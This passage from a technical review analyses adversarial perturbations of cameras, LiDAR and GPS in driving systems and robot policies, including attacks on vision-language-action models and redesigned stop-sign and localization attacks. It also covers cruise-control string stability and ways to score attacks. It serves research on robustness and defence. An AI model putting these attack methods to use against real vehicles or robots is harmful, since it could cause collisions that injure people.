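Growth rates vary widely between states, which the averages don't show. In a task where the arm hangs up a tool, the median growth rate is 0.026 per step, which multiplies a deviation by 1.9 over 24 steps. In the most sensitive 5% of states, the rate is at least 0.114, which multiplies it by 15 or more. In the simplest task, lifting an object, the median growth factor is 1.4, but it exceeds 80 in the most sensitive 5% of states. An error that is harmless in one state can therefore become large within a second if it occurs in another.

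Sensitive states can be partly recognised in advance. Goyal trained a network to tell unstable states from stable ones using only camera images and the robot's readings of its own position. Given one state of each kind, it would identify the unstable one 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting how fast an error would grow. The median growth rate was higher in tasks that need more precision, such as hanging up a tool, but four tasks are too few to show that precision is the cause.

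When the policy chose a new action at every step, only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable. However, Goyal measured distance rather than success, and 24 steps are too few to show whether a deviation eventually makes the task fail.

### Attacks at chosen moments

The idea that some moments matter far more than others is older than these measurements. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) illustrated it with Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Altering one image at step 25 of a run, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward. When they altered an image at step 84, with the ball close to the paddle, the agent moved down instead of up and missed.

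To find the moments when an attack would do most harm, Lin and colleagues measured how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst. A wrong action probably does little harm when the preference is weak, but a strong preference means the agent has learned to value its best action much more than the alternatives. In five Atari games, attacking only when the preference was strong reduced the reward as much as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

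This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the harm is concentrated in a small part of each run. If attacking at every step already reduces the reward to its minimum, many of those attacks are unnecessary, and a random quarter of them might do as much harm. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, attacking every fourth image, regardless of what was happening, caused only about a tenth of the loss caused by attacking every image. Their agents and tasks were very different, though, so this is only indirect evidence that timing matters.

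Strong preference also measures something different from Goyal's growth rate. In Pong, a wrong move loses a point almost at once because there is no time to correct it, even if the paddle is only slightly out of place. In a robot arm, a state can amplify an error long before the error affects the outcome. An error can therefore be decisive because the loop amplifies it or because the margin is small, and a test for only one of these may miss the other.

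### When early matters and when the moment matters

The effect of an early error depends on what happens to it before the next sensitive stretch. Suppose that a car reaches a sharp bend at step 60, and that for ten steps the loop multiplies any deviation by 1.5. The table gives the deviation at the end of the bend after a single push of 1 cm, for three different growth factors on the road before it. (The numbers are for illustration, and a real car would crash long before it was 176 m off course.)

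| Step at which the push comes | Growth factor 0.9 before the bend | Growth factor 1 before the bend | Growth factor 1.1 before the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 cm | 58 cm | 176 m |
| 40 | 7 cm | 58 cm | 3.9 m |
| 60, as the bend begins | 58 cm | 58 cm | 58 cm |
| 65 | 7.6 cm | 7.6 cm | 7.6 cm |
| 70, as the bend ends | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |

If errors fade before the bend, a push does the most harm just as the bend begins. The earliest push is the worst only if errors grow before the bend.

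The Pong example resembles the case where errors fade, since the agent has time to move the paddle back before the ball arrives. The isolated image changes in *ARB4WM* seem to fade too. For robot arms, the evidence fits a growth factor of 1 better, since the deviation usually levels off after a few steps. A displaced arm or object may therefore still be out of place when the robot reaches a state that needs precision. Early errors are more dangerous in this case because they are present for more of the states that need precision, even if they don't grow.

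None of these experiments shows a small error growing exponentially over a whole run. The case for worrying about early perturbations rests more on errors that persist. It is strongest when the policy corrects slowly or not at all, when a disturbance changes something the robot can't reverse, or when many disturbances occur before the system has recovered.

The moment that looks most harmful can also depend on how researchers measure harm. Suppose a robot earns one point for each step it carries a glass, up to 1,000 steps. If it drops the glass at step 990, it still earns about 99% of the maximum reward, but it fails completely if the measure is whether the glass arrives. Total reward makes early failures look worse because the robot loses points on more steps, whereas a test of the final outcome counts a late drop as fully as an early one.

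## Simulated attacks followed from perturbation to crash

An altered camera image endangers a car only if the resulting error in one component, such as a missed stop sign, becomes a failure of the whole vehicle. Few studies follow an attack that far. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that manipulate a vehicle's surroundings and make the whole vehicle fail. They started from 9,748 search results and kept 21 papers.

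In simulations of the whole vehicle, some attacks make the car crash or keep it from finishing its route. Others hide a stop sign from the detector in most images, but the car still stops. Errors that grow in the control loop may cause some of the crashes, but a continuous attack or a single wrong decision at a bad moment may also cause them.

### Drifting away and standing still

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, on ten Bench2Drive routes by altering the camera image once every ten frames. They compared their own attack, which uses an image-generation technique called flow matching, with five existing attacks. The table's second column gives the average distance, across recorded daytime scenes, between the path SimLingo plans from the original image and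 the one it plans from the altered image. The other columns come from closed-loop driving.

| Attack | Shift of planned path on recordings | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| FGSM | 2.6 m | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 7 of 10 |
| PGD | 6.8 m | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 7 of 10 |
| PerC-AL | 2.2 m | 11% | 26% | 1.4 | 5 of 10 |
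| DiffAttack | 1.7 m | 5% | 19% | 0.6 | 7 of 10 |
| NCF | 1.0 m | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Flow matching | 3.4 m | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 6 of 10 |

At least for these six attacks on one model, the size of the error on single images predicted the driving outcome poorly. NCF, which changes the colours of the image, had the smallest effect on the recordings, yet the car never got going on any route. Under PGD, which had the largest effect, the car still covered almost a quarter of the distance.

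Cars that freeze and cars that the attack drives off course both complete little of the route, so Zeng and colleagues distinguish them by plotting the car's distance from its intended route over time, with 10 m marked as a safety threshold. Under NCF and DiffAttack, the distance stays small or the curve ends early. Under the flow-matching attack, it keeps increasing and goes well past 10 m. A stationary car can't leave its route, so a small deviation doesn't necessarily mean that the controller is correcting its errors.

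The two groups overlap more than this contrast suggests. Under the flow-matching attack, the car also got stuck on six of the ten routes. DiffAttack, which Zeng and colleagues class as freezing, had a higher off-road rate than FGSM or PGD. The count of stuck cars includes both cars that never start and cars that have driven into a wall.

The rising curves show that the car ends up far from its route, but not that its errors compound. The 10 m threshold is almost three lane widths, so most of the curve describes what happens after the car has left its lane. The car can reach that threshold without any amplification. At 30 km/h, a car heading 10° away from the road moves sideways by 1.4 m every second and is 10 m off after seven seconds. If it takes the wrong turn at a junction, it can be 10 m off in little more than a second. The shape of the curve could help to distinguish compounding errors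 from a fixed wrong heading. With a constant growth factor above 1, the deviation doubles at regular intervals, while on a fixed wrong heading each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Zeng and colleagues describe a continuous accumulation, which fits both.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the failures to "a cascade of compounding errors", but they also repeated the attack every ten frames until the run ended. The attack may even have been continuous, because their term for the procedure, a "temporal persistence strategy", could mean that each altered image stayed in use until the next one. That would explain how NCF kept every car at the start, which is surprising if nine of every ten images were clean. They also suggest that a single altered image just before a junction would be enough to send the car off course, but their driving tests don't establish this because they all repeat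 the attack.

Freezing may involve feedback too. A stationary car receives almost the same input at the next step, so whatever made it stop may well keep it stopped. In that case the loop preserves the error without making it grow.

### Crashes without sideways drift

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, varied how often attacks altered the camera images of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser. They tested both in the driving simulator CARLA, on one 1,130 m route through a town with dense traffic. The attacks imitated blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects inserted into the images. They left the other sensors, such as the laser scanner, unaffected. Each attack altered every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image (about two per second).

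The table gives the results for blur, with driving scores out of 100.

| System | Images blurred | Driving score | Route completed | Mean distance from lane centre | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100 | 100% | 0.23 m | 0 |
| Transfuser | Every eleventh | 36 | 100% | 0.22 m | 2 |
| Transfuser | Every fourth | 18 | 100% | 0.13 m | 3 |
| Transfuser | All | 0.13 | 65% | 1.47 m | 11 |
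| Interfuser | None | 74 | 74% | 0.14 m | 0 |
| Interfuser | Every eleventh | 70 | 100% | 0.19 m | 0 |
| Interfuser | Every fourth | 26 | 75% | 0.10 m | 1 |
| Interfuser | All | 1.5 | 9% | 5.13 m | 2 |

Transfuser lost more than 99% of its score when every image was blurred, but its errors may not have grown in the same proportion because the score multiplies penalties. Ten unrelated collisions with other vehicles would reduce a perfect score of 100 to 0.6. With severe stripes on every image, Transfuser had a similarly low score of 0.26 because it got stuck after about 3 m, without a recorded collision.

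Continuous blur pushed both cars far out of their lane. But when only every fourth image was blurred, Transfuser stayed closer to the lane centre on average than it did without an attack, and still had three collisions, one with a pedestrian and two with vehicles, according to the penalties. A brief swerve might not show up in a mean over the whole route, but a steadily growing sideways drift can't explain these collisions. Braking too late or misjudging the traffic seems more likely.

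Blur did less harm when applied less often, but the other two attacks showed no such pattern. With faint ghost objects, Transfuser scored 23 when every image was altered, 1.1 when every fourth was, and 60 when every eleventh was. With severe stripes, it scored 0.26, 100 and 22 at the same frequencies. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the result depends on whether the alteration covers something important. That would fit the evidence that some moments are far more sensitive than others.

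Chance could also produce this pattern. Sahu and colleagues appear to have run each setting only once, and one collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score by 40 points. They point out that the simulator has some randomness and that a slight change in one action can alter the behaviour of the surrounding traffic. Without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it got a perfect score in 3 of its 18 attacked runs. The attacks probably didn't improve its driving, so differences of 20 or 30 points between single runs mean little. The near-total losses under continuous blur are too large to attribute to chance, but the finding that two altered images per second can cause a crash needs to be checked with repeated runs.

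### Adding up a robot's action errors

In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked *world-action models*, which predict both a robot's actions and how the scene will change. The robot plans an action chunk, carries out part of it, looks again and replans. The attack altered the camera images each time the robot planned, changing each colour value by at most about 8 levels out of 255.

On 40 simulated tasks with 20 attempts each, the calculated attack reduced one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. It reduced the rates of two other models from 98.1% to 61.5% and from 98.4% to 66.1%. Random noise within the same limit reduced these two rates to 71.0% and 75.2%, which accounts for almost three quarters of the loss. The calculated attack lowered them by about 9 percentage points more. Most of these two models' failures may therefore come from a general sensitivity to noisy images.

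Li and colleagues conclude that failures often come from a gradual drift in the loop rather than from one bad action. In one example, the attacked robot first reaches for the right objects, then slowly strays, knocks things over and fails to grasp the second object. The team also measured the *action shift*, the difference between the actions the robot plans from the altered image and those it would plan from the clean one. The total shift over a run was much larger in failures than in successes.

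This sum adds up the sizes of new errors and does not measure drift. At each planning step, both plans start from the same scene with the robot in the same position, so the action shift leaves out any displacement that earlier errors have caused. In the one-line model, the action shift corresponds to the new error w(t), not to the deviation x(t). The sum therefore cannot fall, even if the robot corrects every error immediately.

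Failed runs may also have larger sums because they last longer. A simulated run usually ends when the robot completes the task, while a failing robot continues until the time limit. If every plan has an action shift of 1, a robot that succeeds after 15 plans has a sum of 15, while one that fails after 30 has a sum of 30. Li and colleagues do not report a comparison that corrects for run length. Comparing all runs after the same number of plans would help, if no robot has finished by then.

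*BadWAM* reports that failed runs tend to have larger action shifts. If this holds for individual plans, the length of the run can't explain it. But larger new errors would make failure more likely even without compounding. Earlier errors could also lead to larger new ones, which would be compounding. Once the robot has knocked something over, it sees unusual images, and its plans may become easier to disturb. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether the shifts in the first few plans predict failure, or stop the attack halfway and compare the position of the robot's hand with that in the matching clean run. In *BadWAM*, as in *ReasonBreak*, the attack continued throughout.

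### How a driving system absorbs missed detections

Many driving systems have several stages between the camera and the brakes, and a later stage can cancel an error from an earlier one. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts its actions. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how later stages affect attacks that hide stop signs from an object detector.

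They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from an approaching car's viewpoint, from 45 m to 4 m away. From these videos, they calculated how often four object detectors recognised each sign at each distance. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign and randomly removed detections to match those rates. They left the rest of the driving system intact, including the tracker, the planner and the controller that operates the brakes.

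The five combinations of attack and detector hid the stop sign in 5% to 71% of images, averaged over all distances. None of them made the car run the sign in any of the ten runs at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph), counting only cases where the car stopped for a normal sign.

One reason is that averaging over all distances exaggerates the attack's effect. The attack with the 71% success rate targeted YOLO v2, an older detector that doesn't recognise even a normal sign from more than 20 m away. The same calculation gives a normal sign a "success rate" of 66%.

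The tracker compensates for many of the remaining misses. It combines detections from successive images into a record of each object, and deletes the record only after the detector has missed the object in several images in a row. In one of the settings that Wang and colleagues used, the number is six. If the detector misses a sign in 12% of images, independently each time, the chance that it misses six particular images in a row is about 3 in a million. At a miss rate of 93%, the chance is 66%. Errors on single images therefore have almost no effect on the car at a moderate rate, but a large effect at a very high rate.

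Missing the sign once also doesn't make the next miss more likely. The car keeps approaching, so the sign looks larger in each image and is usually easier to recognise. The error therefore corrects itself unless the car first reaches the point where it can no longer stop in time. With the firm braking in these tests, that point is about 20 m before the stop line at 35 mph, 15 m at 30 mph and 10 m at 25 mph. An attack causes a violation only if it keeps the sign out of the tracker's records until then, and later misses don't affect the outcome.

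Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with these distances in mind. The table shows how often YOLO v5, a newer detector, missed the sign.

| Distance to the sign | Normal sign | Published attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 11% | 52% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With the redesigned attack, the car ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 35 mph and in eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph it always stopped, because the detector almost always recognised the sign between 15 m and 10 m away. A further change to the attack produced one violation in ten runs at that speed. Across three detectors, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average.

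With the redesigned attack, errors in one component caused the whole car to fail, apparently without any error growing in the loop. The missed detections continued until the car was too close to stop. This resembles the missed ball in Pong more than the exponential growth in the one-line model. A system-level failure is therefore not evidence of compounding. Nor does a failed attack show that the loop would correct a larger or longer disturbance.

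The published attacks did cause violations under some conditions. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 mph, the published attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for the redesigned one. With three different trackers, the published attack caused violations only when the car braked gently. A car that brakes gently must start braking about 36 m from the sign instead of 20 m. The detector often misses a normal sign at that distance too, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations. Hiding a pedestrian was much easier than hiding a stop sign. A published pattern printed on a T-shirt led to a collision in 47% of runs, and a redesigned pattern in 82%.

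The simulation may also make the tracker look more reliable than it is, because Wang and colleagues removed each detection independently of the others. On a real road, successive images of a sign are very similar, so a detector that misses the sign in one image is more likely to miss it in the next. Suppose it misses the sign in half of the images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any given six images in a row is 1 in 64, but if they all come in one stretch, the tracker will lose the sign whenever that stretch lasts six images or more.

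## Evidence from real vehicles and recorded drives

Tests on real cars don't require an assumption about whether a detector's misses cluster, because the car's sensors and surroundings determine that. But researchers can't crash a real car hundreds of times, so these tests are few and small. They confirm that a small error in one component can end in a collision, but they rarely show whether the error grew along the way. Growth is clearer in other field data. In a line of cars on cruise control, a 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph by the seventh car behind the leader. In sensor recordings from self-driving cars, false satellite readings sometimes made the calculated position diverge exponentially from the true one.

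### Altered sensor data on a real street

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered camera images and laser scans in 72 ways, including fog, blur and random noise. They first altered a recorded drive and measured how much the driving software's outputs changed. They then replayed recordings on the car's own computers and dropped the alterations that took too long to compute. This also kept extra delay, which can itself cause instability, out of the results. They fed the remaining alterations into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h along a 450 m public street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings. These street tests, 119 runs in all, were the only closed-loop tests in the study.

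The car used either a camera system modelled on NVIDIA's 2016 steering network or a system based on LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. In the LiDAR system, separate programs found objects in the scans, planned a path around them and steered along it.

The table compares some of the results. The steering error is the mean squared difference between the network's commands on altered and unaltered images. The LiDAR figure is the share of objects that the system still found after the alteration. Both are averages over several strengths of the alteration.

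| Alteration | Effect on the recorded drive | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Finished at full strength |
| Camera: histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values | Steering error 0.65 | Finished at full strength |
| Camera: sun glare | Steering error 1.27 | Turned too little after about half the route |
| Camera: pixelation | Steering error 0.10 | Turned too sharply after 72% |
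| Camera: high-pass filter, which keeps mainly fine detail | Steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% |
| LiDAR: random thinning of points | 74% of objects found | Finished at full strength |
| LiDAR: fewer laser beams | 75% of objects found | Collisions partway |
| LiDAR: Gaussian noise | 88% of objects found | Failed after 13% and 24% in two runs |
| LiDAR: uniform noise | 94% of objects found | Failed after 10% |

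Uniform noise hid only 6% of the objects in the recording, yet it ended a run after a tenth of the route, which is at most 45 m or eight seconds of driving. That leaves little time for errors to build up gradually. Many different LiDAR alterations led to collisions at about the same place near the start, so the car probably met its first difficult spot there. How far a car gets therefore depends on where the street is difficult as well as on how fast errors develop.

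Lambertenghi and colleagues also saw nearby vehicles disappear from the LiDAR system's output for a few scans. In runs that did not fail, the system detected vehicles within 5 m at least 94% of the time on average. But at 20 km/h the car covers 5 m in 0.9 seconds, during which the system processes only four or five scans. Missing a vehicle in three scans in a row could be enough to cause a collision, even if the average detection rate is high.

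Many of the camera failures came later, and Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute some of them to accumulating deviation. They compare the car's average distance from its usual path in failed and successful runs, leaving out the last 5 m before each failure. When the alteration removed part of the image, the average distance was 0.91 m in failed runs and 0.75 m in successful ones. Under the high-pass filter, it was 0.80 m in failed runs and 0.83 m in successful ones, so failure under that filter seems to have been abrupt.

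This comparison is flawed because the team started each alteration at full strength and weakened it only after a failure, so the successful run always had a weaker alteration than the failed ones. A stronger alteration would push the car further off its path even if no deviation grew over time. An average over the run also doesn't show when the deviation arose.

In some collisions, the car turned too little in a bend and was already correcting itself when it drifted into the parked cars just beyond. The street left too little room for a deviation that might otherwise have disappeared. Under histogram equalisation, the steering commands fluctuated more than under any other image alteration, but the car finished the route, perhaps because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

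Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the network with altered copies of its training images. They drove the old and new versions three times each in four conditions: low sun, a wet road, raindrops, and mud on the windscreen. The retrained network completed all twelve of its runs, while the original completed one. The altered copies show the road from the same positions as the originals, so they add no examples of how to steer back after drifting to the side. The improvement therefore probably comes from smaller new errors, not from a smaller growth factor.

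### Realism without repetition

A street test includes things that a simulator has to model, such as tyre grip, slow actuators, changing light and stray laser reflections. But researchers can't repeat the same drive with only the perturbation removed. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran their camera tests in quick succession on one day to keep conditions similar, and compared the car's path with three normal drives. They could not calculate excess deviation because they had no matching unperturbed rollout for each run.

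They also appear to have tested each alteration only once at each strength. If we count the retrained network's twelve successes as repeats of one test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). All the runs were on one street, where the network had also been trained.

The small sample also affects their comparison of recorded data and street driving. Failure on the street had a rank correlation of 0.56 with steering error on recordings and 0.40 with the share of lost objects, so the offline scores were again only a moderate guide. None of the five settings with the largest steering errors were among the five with the highest failure rates, but this result depends largely on how one breaks ties. Each setting had only one run, so its failure rate could only be 0 or 100%, and many settings tie for the highest rate.

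A real run also has to end at the first serious failure, so nobody can observe whether the deviation would have shrunk afterwards. Cutting a run short also distorts any average taken over it.

### A slowdown that grows from car to car

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. Suppose the lead car in a line slows briefly, and each car behind it slows in response. The *amplification ratio* is the largest change in a car's speed divided by the largest change in the speed of the car ahead. A line has *string stability* if disturbances shrink as they pass along it, which requires a ratio below 1.

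At a ratio of 1.2, a lead car that slows by 5 km/h makes the five cars behind it slow by 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4 and 12.4 km/h. At a ratio of 0.8, the five cars slow by 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2 and 1.6 km/h. This is the same calculation as in the one-line model, but each step is the next car back instead of the next moment in time.

Each car can be stable even if the line is not. A car following a leader at constant speed settles at its proper distance, so its Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a small disturbance grows over time, is negative. In an unstable line, the disturbance grows from one car to the next. The same can happen in Polyak and colleagues' chains of stable quantities.

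Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in which a car on cruise control followed a lead car that changed speed in set patterns. They then fitted a model to each car:

acceleration = k₁·(gap − desired gap) + k₂·(speed of the car ahead − own speed).

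In the model, the desired gap increases with speed, and the car's measurements of the gap and of the car ahead can be up to a second old. For all seven cars, the fitted model was string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

A string-unstable line doesn't amplify every disturbance. With the values fitted to one of the cars at its shortest distance, a swing in speed that repeats every 35 seconds grows by about 28% from one car to the next, but swings that repeat more often than about every 19 seconds shrink. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues also found that a moderately long string-unstable line could damp some disturbances in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), an earlier study of a 2015 electric car. The growth per car can also be too small to notice. In a traffic model in *NOVA* (2026), each car enlarges a 90-second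 swing by only 0.65%, which compounds to 14% over 20 cars.

To check their result, Gunter and colleagues drove seven identical cars behind a lead car at 50 mph, all at their shortest following distance. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which put it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the driver took over. On average, each car's drop in speed was about 1.23 times that of the car ahead.

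The fitted model predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so tests with two cars underestimated the instability of the real line. One reason may be that the researchers limited the delay to at most one second, and three of their fourteen fits came within 0.01 seconds of that limit.

In this test, the lead car changed speed only once, and the other cars' responses amplified the change. The test is therefore better evidence of amplification than the attacks that continue until the crash. However, it covered only one line of cars, all the same model, and the driver took over before the disturbance could grow further.

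Later tests found similar results. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that adaptive cruise control in commercial cars is not string stable, largely because it responds slowly. In one experiment it describes, the cruise control took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond. In another, seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked a collision. Longer time gaps between cars helped in some tests.

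Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, let disturbances grow somewhat from one car to the next in return for very short gaps. They want cars to pull away from a traffic light together so that more get through on green. On a former airfield in Berlin, they fitted their controller to a Mercedes that followed another car at just under 3 m and received data from it by radio. Depending on the controller's settings, the peak acceleration it commanded was 3.1% to 7.6% higher than the lead car's. Behind a different lead car, it was 10% to 16% higher. The setting that held the distance most exactly produced the most growth behind the first lead car but the least behind the second, so results from one pair of cars don't reliably predict results for another.

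Massow and colleagues tested only one follower at a time, so they had to extrapolate to longer lines. If the lead car accelerates at 2 m/s² and each follower accelerates 7.6% harder than the car ahead, six cars can follow before a seventh would exceed 3.3 m/s², the highest acceleration the team considers acceptable. They therefore propose limiting the length of the line.

It is unclear whether human drivers do better than automated cars. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, found that disturbances faded in a line of 25 human drivers. But they simulated the matching line of automated cars, using values from Gunter and colleagues, because no large data set of such lines in ordinary traffic exists. Korbmacher and colleagues, however, describe an experiment in which 22 human drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam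 without any outside disturbance.

### A position filter that rejects the truth

A small error can also grow inside the software that calculates a car's position. Self-driving taxis typically have to locate themselves on a map to within centimetres, so they combine GPS, motion sensors and a program that matches laser scans to the map. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied how the positioning system in Baidu's Apollo driving software responds to false GPS readings.

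The system uses a *Kalman filter*, which keeps an estimate of the car's position and of how uncertain that position is. Between position readings, the filter moves the estimate forward using the motion sensors. When a new reading arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way towards it. In one dimension, that part is

P/(P + R),

where P is the variance of the estimate and R is the variance of the reading. Malili's formula for the weight that robot policies give to their readings has the same form.

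Suppose that a GPS reading has a typical error of 20 cm. If the filter's own typical error is 5 cm, the weight is 25/(25 + 400), or about 6%, and a reading that is 10 cm too far left moves the estimate by 6 mm. If the filter's typical error is also 20 cm, the weight is 50% and the same reading moves the estimate by 5 cm. (The numbers are for illustration.)

The filter also checks for *outliers*. If a reading is too far from the current estimate, given the uncertainty of both, the filter discards it or uses only part of it. Normally, this check and the laser positions protect against false GPS readings. Apollo receives five laser positions for every GPS reading, so the laser positions can quickly correct the estimate. In an artificial drive without sensor noise, even the most harmful false readings that Shen and colleagues could find moved the estimate by less than 8 cm in ten seconds.

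Shen and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the search on a four-minute recording of real sensor data from California, again in ten-second periods. In 76% of the periods, the error stayed below 0.9 m, which is enough to take a car off a local road. But in 14% it exceeded 2 m, and in all of those periods it grew exponentially.

The error began to grow when the filter's estimate and the laser positions were both relatively uncertain. The filter then gave GPS the most weight, so a false reading had a large effect and the laser positions corrected it only weakly. As the estimate moved away from the true position, it also moved away from the laser positions, which were still roughly correct, until the outlier check rejected them. The estimate then followed the false GPS readings because no other position source was left to correct it.

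Shen and colleagues call this a *take-over effect*. The error compounds because it makes the filter reject correct readings. Of the four possible causes they tested statistically, the uncertainties of the filter and of the laser positioning had the clearest links to the effect, with moderate correlations of 0.42 and 0.44.

The exponential curve doesn't show that one early false reading would have been enough to produce it, because the false input continued throughout. Shen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful reading at every step, so the input could grow along with the error. Restoring the true GPS signal partway through would help separate the effect of the early error from that of the continuing false input.

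On six recorded drives, attacks lasting up to two minutes produced an error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. These figures use the best settings for each recording. With settings chosen in advance, the averages were 84% and 81%. The length of the attacks helps explain why these rates are so much higher than the 14%. If each ten-second period has a one-in-seven chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others, two minutes will contain at least one vulnerable period about 84% of the time.

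A controller that works as intended turns an error in the estimated position into an error in the car's path. If the estimate is 1 m to the left of the car's true position, the controller steers right until the estimate is in the centre of the lane, which leaves the car 1 m too far right. The recordings come from cars that stayed in their lanes, so they don't contain this movement. When Shen and colleagues took the controller's response into account, the success rates changed by less than 4%.

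Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, developed a defence that uses lane markings. A camera measures the car's position in its lane independently of the filter. If this measurement differs too much from the filter's estimate, the system treats this as an attack and stops the car in its lane. While the car is stopping, the system still combines both sources, but gives less weight to whichever would move the car further sideways.

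On recorded drives, the defence detected every attack before the car would have touched the lane boundary, and it raised no false alarms. Shen and colleagues also tested it in a simulator and on a self-driving chassis the size of a real car. The chassis stopped near the centre of its lane when the defence was on, but when it was off, the chassis left the lane and the researchers had to stop it by hand.

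The defence works only where the camera can find lane markings. This was a minor weakness in the recordings, since fewer than 1% of the attacks reached their goal on a stretch without markings. The defence would offer no protection on an unmarked street like the one where Lambertenghi and colleagues tested their Passat.

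## How to score an attack over a rollout

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on how researchers reduce a rollout to one number. The average deviation can stay small even when the car ends up outside its lane. Using the maximum deviation avoids this problem, but two rollouts can also differ by chance, and a longer rollout has more moments when a large chance difference can occur.

### What averaging does to a growing deviation

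Suppose that an attacked car's excess deviation, its deviation minus that of the matching unperturbed rollout, is

Δ(t) = 0.01 · 1.05ᵗ metres

at step t of a 100-step rollout. It starts at about 1 cm, exceeds 0.5 m for the last 20 steps and ends at 1.32 m. If the deviation is sideways, the car is over the line of an ordinary lane by then. But the mean over the rollout is only

0.01 · (1.05 + 1.05² + … + 1.05¹⁰⁰)/100 = 0.27 m.

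A researcher who requires a mean above 0.5 m would therefore record no success.

A threshold of 0.25 m would count this rollout, but it would also count a car that stays 0.27 m off centre throughout and never comes near the line. The mean also ignores the order of the deviations, so a car that starts 1.32 m off centre and steers back to within 1 cm has the same mean of 0.27 m.

How far the mean falls below the final deviation depends on the shape of the growth. If the deviation is c·t, its mean over T steps is c·(T + 1)/2, so the ratio of mean to final deviation is (T + 1)/(2T), or about one half. If it is c·t², the ratio is (T + 1)(2T + 1)/(6T²), or about one third. For exponential growth with growth factor a, the ratio is

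a·(1 − a⁻ᵀ)/((a − 1)·T).

Over 100 steps, this gives a ratio of mean to final deviation of 0.21 for a = 1.05 and 0.11 for a = 1.1, so the car would have to end up 2.4 m or 4.5 m off, respectively, before the mean reached 0.5 m. Slow exponential growth lowers the ratio less. The ratio falls below one half only if the deviation grows about fivefold during the rollout, and below one third only if it grows about seventeenfold.

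The ratio of final to average displacement error differs in published results. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three path predictors on a moving Audi Q8 at three road crossings, perturbing the numbers that describe the car and its surroundings. In one case, the attack raised the average displacement error by 1.07 m and the final displacement error by 1.84 m. If an attack had to raise the error by 1.5 m to count as a success, this one would succeed on the final error but fail on the average.

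The ratio in that case is 0.58, and across all 18 combinations of predictor, crossing and attack it ranges from 0.48 to 0.61. Linear growth over the 20 predicted steps would give 0.53, so these errors grew roughly in proportion to time. But this result is weak evidence about compounding, because the predictions never steered the car and a predicted path can bend away from the correct one without any feedback.

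In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which also measures open-loop predictions, the errors grow faster. For NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action model for driving, the average displacement error is 0.54 m over 2.5 seconds, 2.26 m over 5 seconds and 3.80 m over 6.4 seconds. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the average, so the error grows with about the square of time. If that pattern holds, the final error after 6.4 seconds would be about three times the average, or 11 to 12 m. The same factor therefore can't convert an average error into a final error in both studies.

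### Runs that end early

If the car in the worked example crashes at step 90, the attack looks weaker by both mean and final deviation. The mean over the 90 completed steps is 0.19 m, down from 0.27 m, because the crash removes the ten largest deviations. The final deviation falls from 1.32 m to 0.81 m.

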